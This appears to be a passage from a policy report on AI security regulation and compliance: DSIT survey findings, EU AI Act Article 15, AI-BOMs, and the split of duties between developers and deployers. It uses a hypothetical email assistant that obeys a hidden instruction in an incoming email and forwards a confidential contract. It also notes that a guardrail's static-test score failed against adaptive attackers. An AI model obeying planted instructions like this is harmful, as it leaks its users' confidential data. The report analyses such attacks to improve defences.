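DSIT also commissioned a survey of 50 firms that sell AI security services, reported in *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). The firms said their clients mainly wanted protection against breaches, disruption and supply chain attacks. Over half also mentioned regulatory requirements, and just under half mentioned contracts. The sample is not statistically representative, and sellers have an interest in describing demand as strong.

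A customer whose agreement with a firm includes a security requirement needs a way to check that the firm meets it. Posture controls are convenient for this because the firm can buy a filter, switch it on and show an auditor the settings page without changing what the assistant does. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would protect the contracts better, but employees would lose a feature and the firm might get no credit for it in the audit.

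There is no accepted certificate for robustness. DSIT found that no single security service for AI systems already in use was common among the providers, and took this as a sign that widely adopted standards are lacking. Prices also varied, with about 35% of the AI security services free to the client and 37% costing £50,000 or more a year.

A guardrail vendor that spends a year hardening its product against adaptive attackers will have trouble proving the improvement to buyers. A competitor can advertise a near-perfect score on a static test set, which costs much less to achieve. Buyers who can't tell the two products apart have little reason to pay more for the better one.

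Organisations have similar incentives to adopt ordinary cyber security controls. Cyber Essentials is a government-endorsed UK certificate for five basic kinds of control, such as firewalls and software updates. The stricter Cyber Essentials Plus adds an external technical assessment. Among large businesses in the breaches survey, 35% held the basic certificate and 12% the stricter one. Some interviewees told DSIT that they sought certification because clients or insurers asked for it. One charity was considering Cyber Essentials Plus as "a means to an end" that would make its insurance cheaper.

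Audits often concentrate on paperwork too. When DSIT asked businesses what their cyber security vulnerability audits had covered, 77% said the auditor checked whether the firm had a cyber security strategy, which an auditor can confirm without testing any systems.

### A complete dashboard

Suppose the firm with the email assistant tracks its controls on a compliance dashboard, where each item turns green when someone uploads the required evidence. All five items are green when a stranger's email arrives with a hidden instruction to forward a contract.

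| Dashboard item | Evidence on file | What happens when the email arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer's card for the current version | Nothing, because a document can't intervene |
| AI-BOM | A signed file with matching hashes | The hashes still match, because the attacker hasn't altered any component |
| Content filters | Settings that show both filters are on | The email passes, because it contains no forbidden material |
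| Prompt injection guardrail | A 2% attack success rate on a static test set | The email passes, because the attacker has practised against the same guardrail |
| Robustness test | An approved report | Nothing, because nobody has fixed the weaknesses in the report |

The assistant sends the contract, and the dashboard still shows "complete". Every entry on the dashboard is accurate, including the 2%, which is MetaSecAlign's real score against static attacks. That score did not hold up against adaptive attackers.

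The last row is based on a real style of compliance check. *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS's guide to part of the EU AI Act, includes a yes/no check on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A report would pass this check even if half the attacks in it had succeeded.

A more useful dashboard would show the share of scenarios in which an adaptive attacker succeeded, the number of tries allowed and the test date. It would also turn the item red whenever someone changed the model, system prompt or tools.

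### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer than most rules to requiring security itself. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises it as requiring high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes its requirement that systems resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The contract theft fits this description, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. It lists data and model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute requires measures against these only "where appropriate".

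The article covers only high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An assistant that summarises supplier emails would not normally be high-risk, but it could be if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the first were due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment also simplified the documentation duties of smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

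When Article 15 does apply, it will be hard to tell whether a system meets it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and aims to inform the standards, benchmarks and measurement methods that the article needs. For most high-risk uses, the company that builds the system assesses its own compliance. Until someone defines "appropriate" numerically, that company could present a good score on a static test as evidence.

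The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the one inside the assistant. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Omnibus did not suspend or postpone these duties. Developers must document their models. Article 55 also requires them to run adversarial tests on the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, but it sets no maximum attack success rate.

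Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. One chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. Another, for models with systemic risk, commits signatories to safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. That chapter mainly covers large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer could follow it without testing anything like the firm's email assistant.

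### Inventories and voluntary standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of a wide range of software and connected devices to produce an SBOM and, as CISA notes, include it in the product's technical documentation. Under the Act as adopted, this applies from December 11, 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply and still omit a library several layers down, where Log4j often was. The Act doesn't separately require manufacturers to list models or datasets.

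US requirements depend on the product. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that makers of internet-connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and that the agency may refuse an application if it is deficient. The government has loosened its rules for software that federal agencies buy. In January 2026 it withdrew the memoranda that had made suppliers attest to their own security practices, and left agencies to judge the risks.

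The G7's AI-BOM guidance is voluntary and addresses both developers and deployers. Morgan Lewis, which advises companies on such rules, expects it to gain practical force through contracts, insurance questionnaires and government purchasing. A supplier could then lose a sale because it has no AI-BOM, even though no law requires one.

The European standards body ETSI has published a broader standard, EN 304 223, which DSIT helped develop from the UK's voluntary AI Security Code of Practice. The code's 13 principles cover matters such as evaluating threats, securing infrastructure and testing. Organisations also often refer to two American sources. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a general method for managing AI risks, and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists common weaknesses, with prompt injection first.

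| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Document, control or result under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Document |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from the same dates | Controls and an "appropriate" level of resilience, with no agreed measure |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding now | Document; adversarial testing for the most capable models, with no pass mark |
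| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Document; tested safeguards for the most capable models |
| Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM duty | Binding from December 2027 | Document |
| G7 AI-BOM guidance | Voluntary | Document |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Controls and testing, with no pass mark |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Documented evaluation, with no pass mark |
| OWASP Top 10 | Voluntary | Recommended controls and adversarial testing |

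Several of these requirements include testing, but none limits how many attacks may succeed. A firm could meet every requirement that applies to its assistant, and the assistant could still leak the contract in response to a well-written malicious email.

### Does mandatory paperwork help?

Critics argue that documentation requirements give firms false assurance. *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, an article by Synack, says that policies describe what a firm intends and only testing produces evidence. Synack sells security testing, so it would benefit if regulators agreed. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that several people in the industry doubt whether the approach of UK government and business, which emphasises policy documents, training and certification, matches the scale of AI-driven threats.

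Some evidence suggests that existing controls can make firms complacent. AI security providers told DSIT that clients with little interest in their services often believed their current measures were sufficient. Few providers answered this question, though, and they may be too quick to blame complacency when a client doesn't buy.

The case for baseline duties starts with the breaches survey, in which 31% of firms using or considering AI had no plans to secure it. A duty to keep an inventory would at least make these firms find out which models they use and what those models can access. Some firms also learn from the process. One medium-sized business told DSIT that working towards Cyber Essentials Plus helped it find gaps it might otherwise have missed.

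Records also make later tests possible, because someone hired to attack the assistant needs to know its model version, system prompt, tools and permissions. The firm needs the same details to repeat the test after an upgrade. Legal duties may also increase the supply of testers, since 51% of AI security providers said legislation would encourage them to offer more services.

The breaches survey can't show which side is right. Large businesses had more security controls than small ones on almost every measure, yet 69% of them reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses. That could mean that controls don't help, that attackers prefer large targets, or that small firms fail to notice attacks. DSIT considers the last explanation possible.

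A rule's effect probably depends largely on its wording. If a regulator only requires a firm to hold a robustness report, the cheapest test is enough. If the report must also state how often an adaptive attacker succeeded and in how many tries, an auditor can still check it in minutes, but the firm has to pay for a proper test and management sees the result.

### Who is responsible for the guardrail?

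The AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. The Act makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 15 and requires the deployer to follow the instructions and monitor the system. But the guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS describes Article 15 as applying to both, so a firm reading it could easily misunderstand its duties.

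The provider may also be a different company from the model's developer. If a firm builds and sells a recruitment assistant that runs on a rented model, it has to make the system secure even though it can't change the model's weights. The security vendor SOCRadar argues that most organisations are in a similar position, because they get their AI through models and products they don't control. They can't enforce everything the Act demands.

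This is a good argument for putting more of the duty on model developers. Only they can train a closed model to ignore planted instructions or attach a probe to its activations. They can also see attacks on many customers, while each customer sees only its own. Customers who use a finished product depend on its vendor in the same way. For example, Microsoft had to fix the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot for its customers.

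Developers can reply that they don't know what a customer will connect to the model. The same model is fairly safe in a tool that summarises public news but much more dangerous in one that can read contracts and send email. Only the firm deploying the model can withhold a tool from it, restrict whom it can email or decide which actions need approval. Anthropic took this position when it advised firms building on the bare Claude Opus 5 to add their own safeguards.

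When two companies share responsibility, each may leave the work to the other. DSIT interviewed a company that houses clients' computers but has no say in what runs on them. "It could be unspeakably awful, but it's not our business", the interviewee said. Buyers can also be passive. A medium-sized retailer or wholesaler knew that its new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication and raised the problem, but adopted the product even though nothing changed.

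A contract can settle some of this in advance. Morgan Lewis suggests that deployers ask vendors where their models come from and what their limits are, and consider requiring an updated AI-BOM whenever a model or dataset changes. For the email assistant, the model's developer could also agree to report how well each version resists prompt injection and to give notice before replacing a version. The firm using the assistant would remain responsible for its tools and permissions, and for testing the complete system. The ETSI standard divides the work similarly, giving testing duties to both developers and system operators. But it is voluntary, and a small firm that rents a model on standard terms may have no chance to negotiate.
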